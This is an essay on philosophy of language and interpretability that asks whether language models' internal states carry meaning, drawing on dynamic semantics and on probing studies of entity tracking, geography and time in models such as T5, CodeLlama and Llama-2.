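If the text had left out the second sentence, three situations would remain possible at the end, and the chest would be empty in two of them, so a reader could not tell whether it was empty. If the text had put the apple on the table, the chest would certainly be empty, though no sentence states this. The same five words therefore lead to different results after different texts. The rule that takes the old set of situations to the new one stays constant, and in dynamic semantics that rule is the sentence's meaning.

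### The argument against the objection

Veltman writes σ[φ] for the state that results from updating the state σ with the sentence φ. For a text of n sentences, the final state is

σₙ = σ₀[φ₁][φ₂]…[φₙ].

Given the reader's starting state σ₀ and the meanings of the sentences, any competent reader's information state is a function of the text. On the dynamic theory, we should expect this of a state that meanings have produced, but the objection treats it as a reason to think that a recovered state has nothing to do with meaning.

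Like the conceptual-role theorists, someone who argues this way can accept the objection's premises and reject its conclusion. If a sentence's meaning is its context change potential, a system applies that meaning when it works out the new state from the old state and the sentence. The argument extends to Othello, since the move C4 changes the board reached after D3 and C3 into a new board, and is undefined on a board where it is illegal.

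The argument has a gap, because a meaning is a function and a probe finds only its value for a particular text. A system could reach the right value without applying the function, for example by relying on the pattern that containers are usually empty after people pick things up from them. To show that a system applies the meaning of "You pick up the key", researchers would have to vary the earlier text and check that the result changes as it should.

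### Lewis's complaint about markers

The states in these theories are sets of possible worlds, or sets of ways to assign things to variables. A network contains only numbers, and a probe can at best turn them into a formula such as contains(chest, apple) with the label "true", which is another string of symbols.

David Lewis's objection to "semantic markers" applies here. Linguists such as Katz and Postal used these markers to explain the meaning of an expression, so that "bachelor" might become a bundle like Human, Male, Unmarried. Lewis (1970), in *General Semantics*, objected that the markers are themselves words in an artificial language, which he called Markerese. Someone could learn to translate English into Markerese without knowing the conditions under which a single English sentence would be true. Translating English into Latin would explain its meaning almost as well. For Lewis,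 semantics has to deal with relations between symbols and things that are not symbols.

A sceptic can say the same of a probed network. The network turns English into activations, the probe turns activations into formulas, and the experimenter, who knows what a chest is, interprets the formulas. Kamp's structures don't supply this interpretation, because conditions like man(x) are true or false only relative to a model, which specifies what things there are and which of them are men. For example, the text about the man who sat down was true because of facts about Raj.

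Veltman's system may seem to suit the sceptic even better. His "possible worlds" are sets of atomic sentences, each containing the sentences that would be true in that world. He also distinguishes acceptance from truth. If a text is wrong, its reader may have to accept that the apple is in the chest when it is somewhere else.

But Lewis was describing what a theory of meaning has to mention, not what a speaker must have in their head. He separated the study of abstract languages, which pair symbols with aspects of the world, from the study of the psychological and social facts that make one of these languages the one a population uses. "Only confusion comes of mixing these two topics," he wrote. A person who reads about the chest doesn't have a set of possible worlds in their brain either. So the complaint doesn't show that a network's states lack truth conditions, though it does show that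 if they have any, something other than the formulas must explain why.

Dynamic semantics doesn't offer that explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that dynamic predicate logic takes the meaning of "horse" as given and stipulates that the speaker has the concept. The general framework also doesn't specify what information states are, or whether they include the reader's surroundings. *Comments on dynamic semantics*, the text of a 2007 talk, gives the unclear nature of these states as one reason to doubt the project's philosophical basis.

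Someone can follow a story without knowing what its nouns refer to, as in "The dax is in the blick. The wug is in there too. You pick up the dax." Any English speaker can work out that the wug is still in the blick and the dax is not, even though none of them could fetch a wug. A person who couldn't work this out would be missing part of what the sentences mean. Tracking the discourse is therefore a part of understanding that Bender and Koller's octopus could have without knowing what a coconut is. It isn't enough for meaning as Bender and Koller define it, which is a relation to a speaker's intent about something outside language.

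### If updating belongs to pragmatics

Many philosophers deny that meaning is context change potential. Karen Lewis accepts that conversations have contexts and that utterances change them, much as dynamic semanticists describe. But she assigns the changes to pragmatics, the part of communication that depends on general reasoning about what people are doing when they speak, and holds that the sentence itself has ordinary, static content. Part of her case is that people make similar updates without language. If a stranger walks into the room, for example, one can say "He looks tired" although nobody has mentioned him.

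If she is right, a network that tracks the chest has drawn the conclusion a sensible reader would draw from a meaning, but has not applied a meaning in the strict sense. This does little to help the sceptic's case, because Bender and Koller define understanding as recovering what a speaker intends in a particular context, which is mainly what pragmatics studies.

For plain descriptive sentences, the choice between the two theories makes little difference. Veltman proves that when a sentence combines simple facts using only "not", "and" and "or", updating with it keeps just the situations in which it is true. Applying the update to the state in which every possibility is open gives the sentence's truth conditions, and the update can be recovered from those truth conditions. He says the dynamic approach has nothing extra to offer for such sentences.

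The theories differ on words like "might". On Veltman's account, "The apple might be in the chest" tests whether the apple is in the chest in at least one of the situations still open, without removing any of them. If there is no such situation, a reader must reject the sentence. Similarly, someone who hears a knock can sensibly say "Maybe it's John" before discovering that it's Mary, but not after.

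Johan van Benthem proved that an update amounts to keeping the worlds in some fixed set exactly when it meets two conditions. It must never add a world, and it must give the same result whether one applies it to all the worlds together or applies it to each separately and combines the results. "Might" violates the second condition. Suppose two worlds are still open, one with the apple in the chest and one with the apple on the table. "The apple might be in the chest" keeps both worlds when applied to them together, but eliminates the table world when applied to it alone.

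"You pick up the key" violates the first condition if the possibilities are snapshots of the room, because the key is now in a new place. If each possibility is a whole history of the room, the sentence only removes the histories in which you don't pick it up. So part of what looks dynamic depends on how the theorist chooses to describe the possibilities.

Rothschild and Yalcin (2017), in *On the Dynamics of Conversation*, argue that the line between static and dynamic is less clear than the debate assumes. They call a system strongly static if it belongs to a generalised version of the class that van Benthem's theorem covers, and weakly static if it also allows a commonly recognised kind of context dependence. Some standard dynamic systems are weakly static.

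The argument against the objection can still be made in a weaker form, without the claim that updating is meaning by definition. Whichever theory is right, nobody can update correctly on a wide range of descriptive sentences without being sensitive to differences in their content.

### Beakers and text adventures

A year before Othello-GPT, Li, Nye and Andreas looked for information states in two language models, BART and T5. Their paper, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), presented the results as an empirical response to Bender and Koller. In their main illustration, a chest holds only a key, and you pick the key up. A continuation in which you then take an apple out of the chest would make no sense. Keeping track of what is in the chest would therefore help a model continue the text well.

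The first set of texts, Alchemy, gives the amount and colour of liquid in each of several beakers, followed by human-written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing the liquids. The text determines the contents of every beaker at every step. The second set comes from TextWorld, a generator of text adventure games. A player may not have explored everything, so the text can leave open, for instance, whether an old key fits a door. The probe therefore had to label each proposition as true, false or unknown, which makes its target an information state and not just a situation.

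The researchers trained both models further on these texts, froze them, and fitted linear probes to the activations at the words describing each object. The table gives the percentage of cases the probe got entirely right, first for a single beaker or TextWorld entity (or pair of entities), then for the whole state.

| Source of the answer | One beaker | All beakers | One TextWorld entity | Whole TextWorld state |
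|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Network with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assume nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The beaker result is weaker than its 75% accuracy suggests. Assuming that nothing has changed gives the right answer for 62.7% of the beakers, and a probe on an untrained network does slightly better. On the scale Garg uses for Othello probes, T5 covers only about a third of the distance from the "nothing has changed" score to a perfect one. Whole states are right so rarely because errors accumulate across the seven beakers. A probe that got each one right 75% of the time, independently, would get all seven right about 13% of the time. The TextWorld evidence is stronger. On single entities, T5 covers about 83% of the distance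 from the best simple guess to a perfect score, though it still gets nearly half of the whole states wrong.

A T5 that had never trained on Alchemy texts still scored 74.1% on single beakers, while a network that had trained only on them scored 62.8%, no better than assuming that nothing had changed. So the models had mostly learned what pouring and draining do from ordinary writing. The beakers' final contents are a function of both the text and the meanings of words like "pour" and "drain", which the models had to learn.

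The probes also showed where in the text the models stored the information. The encoders in BART and T5 read the whole text in both directions, so the activations at an early word can reflect a later event. In Alchemy, probes recovered a beaker's final contents best from the colour word in its opening description. The information was much less localized in TextWorld, where probes that read an object's state from mentions of a different object did only one to three percentage points worse.

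To test whether the models used these states, Li, Nye and Andreas wrote pairs of texts that began identically but ended by emptying different beakers. They then replaced the first text's activations for the beaker emptied in the second text with the second text's own. No real text had produced this mixture, but it should represent both beakers as empty. T5's next instruction made sense with both beakers empty 75.4% of the time, up from 37.9% before the swap. For BART the figure rose from 20.4% to 57.7%.

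They acknowledge the limits of their results. Even the best model's complete state was recoverable only 53.8% of the time, on tasks most people would find very simple. The swaps show that the states affect the output in a general way, but they don't show whether a model's mistakes come from mistakes in its states. The tasks also use only the simplest parts of dynamic semantics, with no interesting quantification, and the rooms are far simpler than an island with a coconut catapult. They claim to have found models of meaning only in a "narrow sense", which seems about right for 2021.

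### Seven boxes

Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster built a more direct test in 2023. A text lists the contents of seven boxes, describes some changes and ends with an unfinished sentence. For example, the peach starts in Box 1 and the apple in Box 0. Someone puts the watch into Box 1 and moves the apple there too. A model that has followed the text should complete "Box 1 contains the" with the peach, the watch and the apple. Kim and Schuster found that pretrained models could do this over several changes, but only to a limited extent. A follow-up study in 2024 found that training on code significantly improves this ability.

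Other researchers have studied binding, which is how a model keeps track of which object goes with which box when nothing changes. Models often do this by position. If the peach and Box 1 form the second pair in the list, the model answers a question about Box 1 by looking up its position, "second", and then retrieving the object at that position. Work from 2025 found that position is one of at least three mechanisms models use, and that the mix depends on the context.

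Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, asked what happens when the boxes' contents do change. They studied three open models, Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, all well behind the best models of 2026. On a simple reading of dynamic semantics, a model should update its record of all seven boxes with each sentence. To look for such a record, they trained linear probes on the activations at the last word before the answer. One set of probes was trained to predict where each object was, and another to predict only whether it was in the box named in the question.

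For objects mentioned in the text, probes of CodeLlama identified the right box less than 30% of the time, where chance is about 12%. They were right nearly 90% of the time about whether an object was in the named box, where chance is 50%. The researchers also looked for the updated contents of the affected boxes at each sentence that described a change, but found none. Successive layers did not handle the changes one after another either. The model seems to leave the facts where they are in the text and gather the relevant ones when it reaches the question. The small networks that composed swaps in a tree worked differently, and Tang and colleagues suspect this is because the texts here name each object that moves.

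The result matters less to dynamic semantics than it may seem, because the theory specifies a function, and a system can compute a function without writing down every intermediate value. A model that could correctly answer a question about any of the boxes would have the right final state in the sense the theory requires. However, the 90% is poor evidence for a world model, because the probes read the contents of the named box just before the model stated them, and so found little more than the answer it was about to give. By the test that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed, a state isn't emergent if one can read it just as easily from the output.

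How models handle removal is more revealing. When a text says to remove the jar from Box 2, CodeLlama attaches something like a tag to the word "jar". The tag later lowers the jar's rank among the possible answers, whichever box the question is about. This works in the original test because each object occurs only once in the whole world. Tang and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on three other kinds of text, and wrote 300 texts of each kind. The last two columns show how often the models wrongly left the object out.

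| Text | Correct answer | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | The hat is still in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. | A pill is still in Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. | The peach is in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

When the researchers erased the tag at the word for the removed object, CodeLlama restored the missing object in 66% of its failures with the hat and 73% of those with the pills. In their earlier tests on ordinary removals, erasing the tag at the box number had made no difference. The tag explains the peach failures less well, since erasing it restored only 24% of them, probably because the model also has to get the order of the two instructions right.

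The hat example is a slightly unfair test. On Heim's theory, updating a context with a sentence is undefined if the context doesn't already include what the sentence presupposes. "Remove the hat from Box 0" presupposes that the hat is in Box 0. A reader who has just learned that the hat is in Box 3 might reasonably decide that the writer meant Box 3.

The mistake with the two pills can't be excused in this way. The pills are two discourse referents that share a word, and someone who understands the text removes only one of them. CodeLlama often loses both, because its tag follows the word. In those cases the sceptic can fairly say that the model tracked form when it should have tracked the referents that the form introduced. The larger model makes the mistake about half as often. But the right and wrong answers are both functions of the text, so the sceptic needs something other than the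 objection to explain what CodeLlama got wrong.

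## Geography and time, which no single text fixes

Premise 1 of the objection, that the world state is a function of the input tokens, is false for geography because a city's name doesn't contain its position. The prompt "Paris" could mean either the capital of France or the town in Texas. If a network's activations for "Paris" reveal where the city is, the network must have added information that isn't in the prompt.

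A sceptic can defend the premise by counting the whole training corpus as input, but that makes it true by definition. Experiments can test a narrower version, which says that a city's position follows from distributional associations, meaning facts about which words tend to occur near each other in a corpus. For example, "Paris" often appears near "Seine", "Lyon" and "euros". A network that stored only such facts might place the city fairly well without containing anything we would call a map.

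### Coordinates from a name

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a literal map of the world inside Llama-2, a family of language models with up to 70 billion weights. Gary Marcus disputed their claim about space and time the same year. They fed the models names such as "Caspian Sea" and "Dante Alighieri", recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from them. They tested the probes on other names.

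The scores below are R² values, the share of the variation in the true coordinates or dates that the predictions explain. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The last column is a floor that Garg calculated from the spelling of the names.

| What the probe predicts | Names | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Spelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
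| Location of places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Location of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| Publication date of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Probes with a hidden layer did hardly any better than linear ones. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have the basic ingredients of a world model but did not claim to have found a complete one.

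They also saw how the result might mislead. Suppose a model has one feature for "is in France", another for "is in Peru" and so on, but doesn't represent where the countries are in relation to each other. A probe could learn to multiply each feature by that country's average latitude and add up the results. Its predictions would be good, but all the information about where the countries are would come from the probe.

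To test whether the model has a geographic layout of its own, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations fell closer to its true location than its own prediction did. For the largest model, this share was about 7% when the training data included every country and 16% for places in a country left out of training. Random guessing gives 50%. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own layout, and they allow that it might instead have a hierarchy of features for regions that don't follow national borders.

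Garg's floor tests a cruder explanation, that the spelling of a name is enough to predict its location. It is trained on the same names as the probe but uses only counts of two- to four-letter sequences. Endings like "-grad" and "-ton" give clues to where a town is, and many of the American names include a state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Worldwide, Llama-2's probes still close 70% to 77% of the gap between this floor and a perfect score, so spelling cannot explain most of what they add.

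In New York City, place names often include a borough or a street number, which can reveal the location. The larger model's score of 0.36 is within the floor's margin of error, and the smaller model's 0.22 is below the floor. These scores don't support Gurnee and Tegmark's suggestion that large enough models might form detailed maps of single cities.

However, the spelling baseline uses no text from the corpus, such as sentences about Marseille, so it can't show how well word co-occurrence statistics would perform.

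### Maps from newspapers

Psychologists had drawn maps from word statistics long before Llama-2. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) reasoned that newspapers tend to mention neighbouring cities in similar contexts. They took 50 large American cities and samples of three newspapers from the mid-1990s, and used latent semantic analysis to compress the record of which words occur in which paragraphs into 300 numbers per word. They compared these numbers for every pair of cities, then arranged the cities in two dimensions so that similar ones lay close together.

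One axis of the sheet correlated with longitude (between 0.29 and 0.61, depending on the newspaper) and the other with latitude (between 0.32 and 0.44). This map was much less accurate than the one produced by 28 students from Memphis, who marked the same cities on a nearly blank page. The students' average positions correlated with the true ones at above 0.8. Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, which might have produced the correlations in the newspapers, so Louwerse and Zwaan also counted how often the city names occurred within a few words of each other in a corpus of a trillion words, and found correlations of 0.36 and 0.32.

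Louwerse and Zwaan point out that their method can't distinguish the real map from one with north and south swapped. The same problem arises with an Othello board rotated 180 degrees.

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, brought the question to neural language models. They illustrate how text can carry geography without describing it with the example of Copenhagen and Malmö, which are in different countries but joined by a bridge that people write about. A large corpus contains many such hints. They used linear probes to predict the locations of 3,527 cities from the activations of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The average error was between 2,500 and 5,000 kilometres, which is accurate enough to get the continent roughly right. The models had no clear advantage over Word2Vec, an older system that gives each word a single fixed list of numbers. Larger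 models did better than smaller versions of the same design, and the largest they tested was still about 200 times smaller than Llama-2-70B.

### One fixed vector for each word

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the comparison with Word2Vec and two similar systems on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures. These systems give each word a single static vector, a compressed record of the words it occurs near, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name, so no network processed the name, and trained the same kind of linear probe on these averages.

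The averaged vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2. For year of death, they reached 0.42 to 0.57, compared with 0.79 to 0.84.

Barenholtz also looked for words whose vectors are closer to the names of places in one direction than in another. British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising" are closer to the names of eastern places, "ucla" and "purdue" to western ones, and words like "dengue" and "mozambican" to southern ones. Some of these words correlate with a coordinate at up to 0.45, although none of them contains one.

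Paris in France and Paris in Texas have the same averaged vector. To separate them, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector, based on the words around links to the article and the articles it is linked with. The table compares representations on the 5,984 test places that have such a vector. The last column is the correlation between predicted and true positions after subtracting each country's average, so it measures only how well a probe arranges places within their countries.

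| Representation | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Order within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Wikipedia2Vec word vectors, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.13 / 0.09 |
| Wikipedia2Vec article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

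The article vectors match Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, on R². For year of death they also match Llama-2-7B. Barenholtz treats this comparison cautiously because the right place is already identified for each article vector, and the names also came from Wikipedia. The comparison shows only that fixed associations can support most of the probe's performance once it has been established which Paris is meant.

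The match with Pythia is also less close than R² suggests. R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large errors can outweigh many good predictions. Pythia's typical error is less than half that of the article vectors.

Barenholtz shows that a model can get a high R² with very little knowledge of geography. Someone who knew only each place's country, and always guessed the average position of that country's places, would score 0.96, higher than any network in the comparison. Someone who knew only each historical figure's century would score almost exactly 1, because the dates cover nearly 2,800 years. Most of Llama-2's advantage over the word vectors comes from getting the country or the century right. People in one country share a currency, a language and institutions, which affect the words that appear near its place names. Within centuries, no representation put people in any meaningful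 order.

One of Barenholtz's further tests is more favorable to the networks. It removed from the activations everything that a weighted sum could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on what was left. This probe could no longer predict coordinates overall, but for Llama-2-7B its correlations within countries were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with the original probe's 0.35 and 0.23 on the same places. The original probe had presumably fitted mainly the differences between countries, which dominate the score. Removing whatever the static word vectors could predict as well lowered the new probe's correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. So averaged word vectors don't account for a fair amount of the information in the activations about where places lie within countries, although article vectors might account for more of it.

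The network's processing also matters. The average of the vectors that Llama-2-7B assigns to a name's tokens, taken before any further computation, predicts latitude and longitude with R² values of only 0.53 and 0.60. If that average is the simple function used for comparison, the map meets the "learned" condition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg.

In the last and hardest test, Barenholtz trained probes on places in four continents and used them to predict the coordinates of places in the fifth, with each continent held out in turn. Every representation did worse than guessing the average of the correct coordinates. For the Americas, Llama-2-7B's median error in longitude was 152 degrees out of a possible 180.

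Barenholtz concludes that successful probes can't distinguish a map from distributional associations, not that language models lack maps. Researchers still infer that the models have them. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) subtract the vectors of late texts from those of early ones to get an axis for time, then rank other texts along it. They used this method on State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, among other material, and present their results as a further sign that the models' representations reflect the real world. But speeches from the same few years mention the same wars and politicians, so these results should be compared with how well fixed word vectors order the speeches.

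### Twelve months in a circle

It may seem odd that facts about neighbouring words should contain any geography. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove that under one assumption they must. The assumption is that how often two words occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between the things they name. In symbols,

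P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(distance between i and j),

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, P(i) and P(j) are the frequencies of each word, and C is some function of distance.

Systems like Word2Vec in effect compress a huge table. The entry for words i and j is roughly log[P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))], which is positive when the words occur together more often than expected by chance. They find the few patterns that account for most of the table and give each word one coordinate per pattern.

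The months make a good example because the year wraps round, so December and January count as neighbours. Suppose the table's entry is 1 for a month with itself, 1/2 for neighbouring months, 1/4 for months two apart, and so on down to 1/64 for months six apart. A pattern assigns a number to every month. We apply the table to a pattern by replacing each month's number with a sum of all twelve numbers, weighted by that month's row in the table. The patterns that matter are the eigenvectors, which this operation only multiplies by a constant. The larger the constant, the more of the table the pattern accounts for.

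Waves have this property. Give month m the number cos(30m°), which rises and falls once a year. The two months at a distance of d from month m have the same weight, and their numbers add up to

cos(30(m + d)°) + cos(30(m − d)°) = 2 cos(30d°) cos(30m°).

This is a multiple of month m's own number, and the multiple depends on d but not on m. The month six away has no partner, but its number is −cos(30m°). Adding these with the weights above gives 1.98 times cos(30m°) for every month. The sine wave has the same constant, 1.98. Waves that rise and fall twice a year have a constant of 0.98, and faster waves have smaller ones. The only pattern with a larger constant gives all twelve months the same number, so it doesn't distinguish them.

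The two best patterns for distinguishing the months are therefore the yearly cosine and sine, and plotting each month by its values on them produces a circle. January is at 30 degrees, February at 60 and December at 360, next to January. Karkada and colleagues found this circle in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They had to leave May out of the word-vector plot because "may" is also a verb. This wasn't a problem in the language model, since the prompt made clear that the word was a month.

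Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve built from slow waves and progressively faster ones. A linear probe can recover the date by adding these waves together to approximate a straight line. According to the theory, for evenly spaced points, the squared error with r patterns shrinks roughly as 1/r along a line and as 1/√r on a map, so a map needs more patterns for the same precision. The 48 contiguous American states are not evenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues computed their patterns numerically, assuming that only distance matters. The results broadly resembled the patterns in word vectors and in Gemma.

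This theory gives a reason to be cautious about the held-out continents. Suppose a linear probe is trained to predict a month's number from its position on a perfect circle, using only January to June. The best fit gives December the same number as January, and November the same number as February. The circle contains all the information about the months' order, but the probe fails because the curve turns back in the half of the year outside the training data. Longitude also wraps round, so when a probe puts the Americas on the wrong side of the globe, the error may be due as much to the limits of linear extrapolation as to the network.

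### Deleting the sentences that name two months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle arises because writers often mention neighbouring months together, as in "between March and April". In the table from Wikipedia, they replaced the entry for every pair of months with the value expected by chance, which removed any information about which months tend to appear together. The vectors still formed a circle, with the months in the right order.

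The circle survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. December and January relate similarly to "ski" and other winter words, so their vectors stay close even when the table no longer links them directly. Karkada and colleagues model this by giving each word a time of year at which it is most common, and making how often two words occur together depend on how far apart those times are. The time of year is a latent variable that shapes the statistics of the whole vocabulary without being written in any one sentence.

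The effect is so robust because every seasonal word in the table strengthens the yearly wave, while the deletion affects only 12 × 12 = 144 of 625 million entries. A vocabulary of just the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, even with the entries between months deleted. The words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not restore that order.

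### Statistics instead of a map, or statistics that carry one

Karkada and colleagues' proof suggests that Gurnee and Tegmark presented a false choice between superficial statistics and representations that reflect the real world. Barenholtz accepts that choice and treats static word vectors as an example of superficial statistics. Some road atlases include a table of the distances between towns, which anyone with a pair of compasses could use to draw a map. If words for nearby places occur together more often, a corpus contains a very noisy table of the same kind. The success of static vectors then shows that word statistics contain a blurred map, which is no reason to think that Llama-2 lacks one.

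A paper map can represent a place without understanding geography. This answers a sceptic who objects that the argument proves too much, since hardly anyone would say that a list of 300 numbers per word understands geography. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise allow states to have content in a system with no understanding. Their first condition for content is that a state carries information about the thing it represents, and word statistics seem to meet it. For example, people wrote about the bridge to Malmö because somebody built one there. In Karkada and colleagues' data, the curve for historical years has kinks at the two world wars, which many Wikipedia articles discuss.

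The associations are not purely spatial, though. British spelling suggests an eastern location because of where Britain's former colonies lie, and it would be just as useful for mapping the old empire. Barenholtz's evidence that most of the signal sorts places by country fits this better than it fits a map with accurate distances. A network could encode which places belong together, and roughly which groups are neighbours, while encoding very little about the distances between them.

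In *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012), Louwerse and Nick Benesh used a method that had worked for American cities to show that the words of *The Lord of the Rings* encode the layout of Middle-earth. Because Middle-earth is fictional, recovering a map from text shows only that some layout shaped the text, not that the layout was real. Avery, Goldstone and Jones, in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, call this ability surprising in models that notoriously lack any grounding in perception. Someone who thinks that causes determine what a state is about can distinguish the two cases, because newspapers trace back to real cities and the novel to Tolkien's imagination. That distinction is not available to someone who thinks only structure matters, since a map of Middle-earth is as good a structure as a map of Ohio.

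The sceptic's narrower premise is therefore mostly right about the coarse map, since simple associations account for much of what probes recover. But it no longer supports the conclusion that the map is only about form, because the associations themselves depend on where things are. It also leaves open whether a network ever uses the positions themselves, for instance to work out which of two cities is nearer. That question also matters for Coelho Mollo and Millière's second condition, since training can select a state for tracking location only if tracking location helps the network predict.

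### Moving a city

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons that respond to place or date. The activation of one neuron in Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19", then fixed the neuron's activation at different values. This changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

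They also switched off individual neurons that track location and looked for the words that became hardest to predict. For one neuron, these were mostly codes for types of climate. For another, the word was often "Europe", as in a sentence describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. The neurons evidently contribute to predictions, but climates and continents are facts about regions, so a network that only sorted places into groups could show the same effects.

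*More than Correlation* (2023) describes a more direct test. The researchers trained a classifier to name a city's country from the last layer of a language model, and edited the activations at earlier layers. If the model relies on its coordinates, pushing Tokyo's activations toward the coordinates of Buenos Aires should change the classifier's output to Argentina. This design is limited as a test for a map because the experimenters' classifier is not part of the model, and its output is again a country.

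Tests on described scenes get closer to spatial reasoning. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model encodes the positions of described objects in a three-dimensional internal space. Moving an object in this space changed the model's answer as intended in 446 of 600 cases. The edits always worked for "above", "below" and "left", but only 62 of 100 worked for "in front" and 5 of 100 for "behind". If the model read both answers off a single front-to-back axis, moving an object in either direction should work about equally well. Because the text states where these objects are, the result doesn't carry over to cities, but it shows that an intervention can reveal things a probe can't.

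Calendar arithmetic offers another way to test whether a model uses its circle of months. November is at 330 degrees on the circle. Adding five months, or 150 degrees, gives 480 degrees, which is the same position as 120 degrees, or April. A model could answer "Five months after November" this way. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models use wave-like structure for addition. But Feucht and colleagues (2026), in one of the studies they cite, conclude that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts using base-10 addition, which suggests that a model can contain a circle of months and still do the sum another way.

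Barenholtz recommends tests in which a place's location conflicts with what its name and associations suggest. For example, a ship 400 kilometres due south of Marseille is closer to Menorca than to any part of France. The words that usually appear near "Marseille" favour a French answer, so an answer of Menorca would be some evidence that the model uses position. Researchers could then edit the model's activations to move Marseille two degrees east, which on a real map would put the ship just off Sardinia. If the answer changed from Menorca to Sardinia, and similar edits worked for other cities, it would be hard to explain the result by a learned association between Marseille and France.

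## Would the objection also deny meaning to human perception?

Someone on a ship off Marseille can look at the city instead of reading its name. Most people would say that this person sees Marseille, and would hesitate to say that Llama-2's activations are about it in the same way. But seeing starts from an input too. Light falls on the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, and impulses travel along the optic nerve. What the brain does next depends on those impulses and on the brain itself, which evolution and learning have shaped. This suggests a reply to the objection, usually called a parity argument:

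1. A percept (the state someone is in when things look a certain way) is a function of sensory input and of a nervous system shaped by evolution and learning.
2. If being a function of the input showed that a state is only about the input, percepts would be only about patterns of stimulation.
3. Percepts are often about things in the world, such as cities.
4. Therefore, being a function of the input does not show that a state is only about the input.

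The philosopher Tyler Burge defends a version of the first step, which he calls the proximality principle. He holds that the same stimulation, arriving at a perceiver in the same prior state, produces the same kind of percept, whatever is in front of the eyes. John McDowell rejects this because he thinks seeing a city and having a perfect hallucination of one are different kinds of state, since only the first involves a city. But the brain could be in the same condition both times, and a network's activations correspond to the brain's condition.

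The argument as stated has a gap. Its first step is that the *percept* is a function of the input, while the objection's first premise is that the *world state* is. A sceptic can therefore reply that the moves of an Othello game determine the state of the board, but the light reaching the eye doesn't determine what is in front of it. Theorists of vision have long disagreed about whether the light does.

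### Tokens, light and nerve impulses

Searle's Chinese Room (1980) led to an early argument similar to the parity argument. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook for matching symbols. Some critics proposed putting the program in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle answered that some symbols would then come from the camera and others would work the motors, but the person inside would still be matching shapes. One could say something similar of a cell in the visual cortex, which receives only signals from other cells. Searle didn't conclude that people understand nothing, because he held that brains have causal powers that a program doesn't have just by being a program. He may be right, but his claim about brains doesn't depend on whether their states are functions of an input. *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) agrees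 with Searle about the original room for a different reason, which is that a primitive rulebook contains no internal model of what the language means.

*Text as a source of perceptual signal* (Yetman, 2025) comes closest to making the parity argument about language models. Perception begins when an agent is receptive to a signal, such as light, pressure waves or chemicals in the air. Yetman argues that human-written text carries enough information about the world to be another such signal, and that recent language models are receptive to it in the right way. Yetman accepts that this doesn't make the models perceivers, but concludes that a system can ground its symbols with text as its only input.

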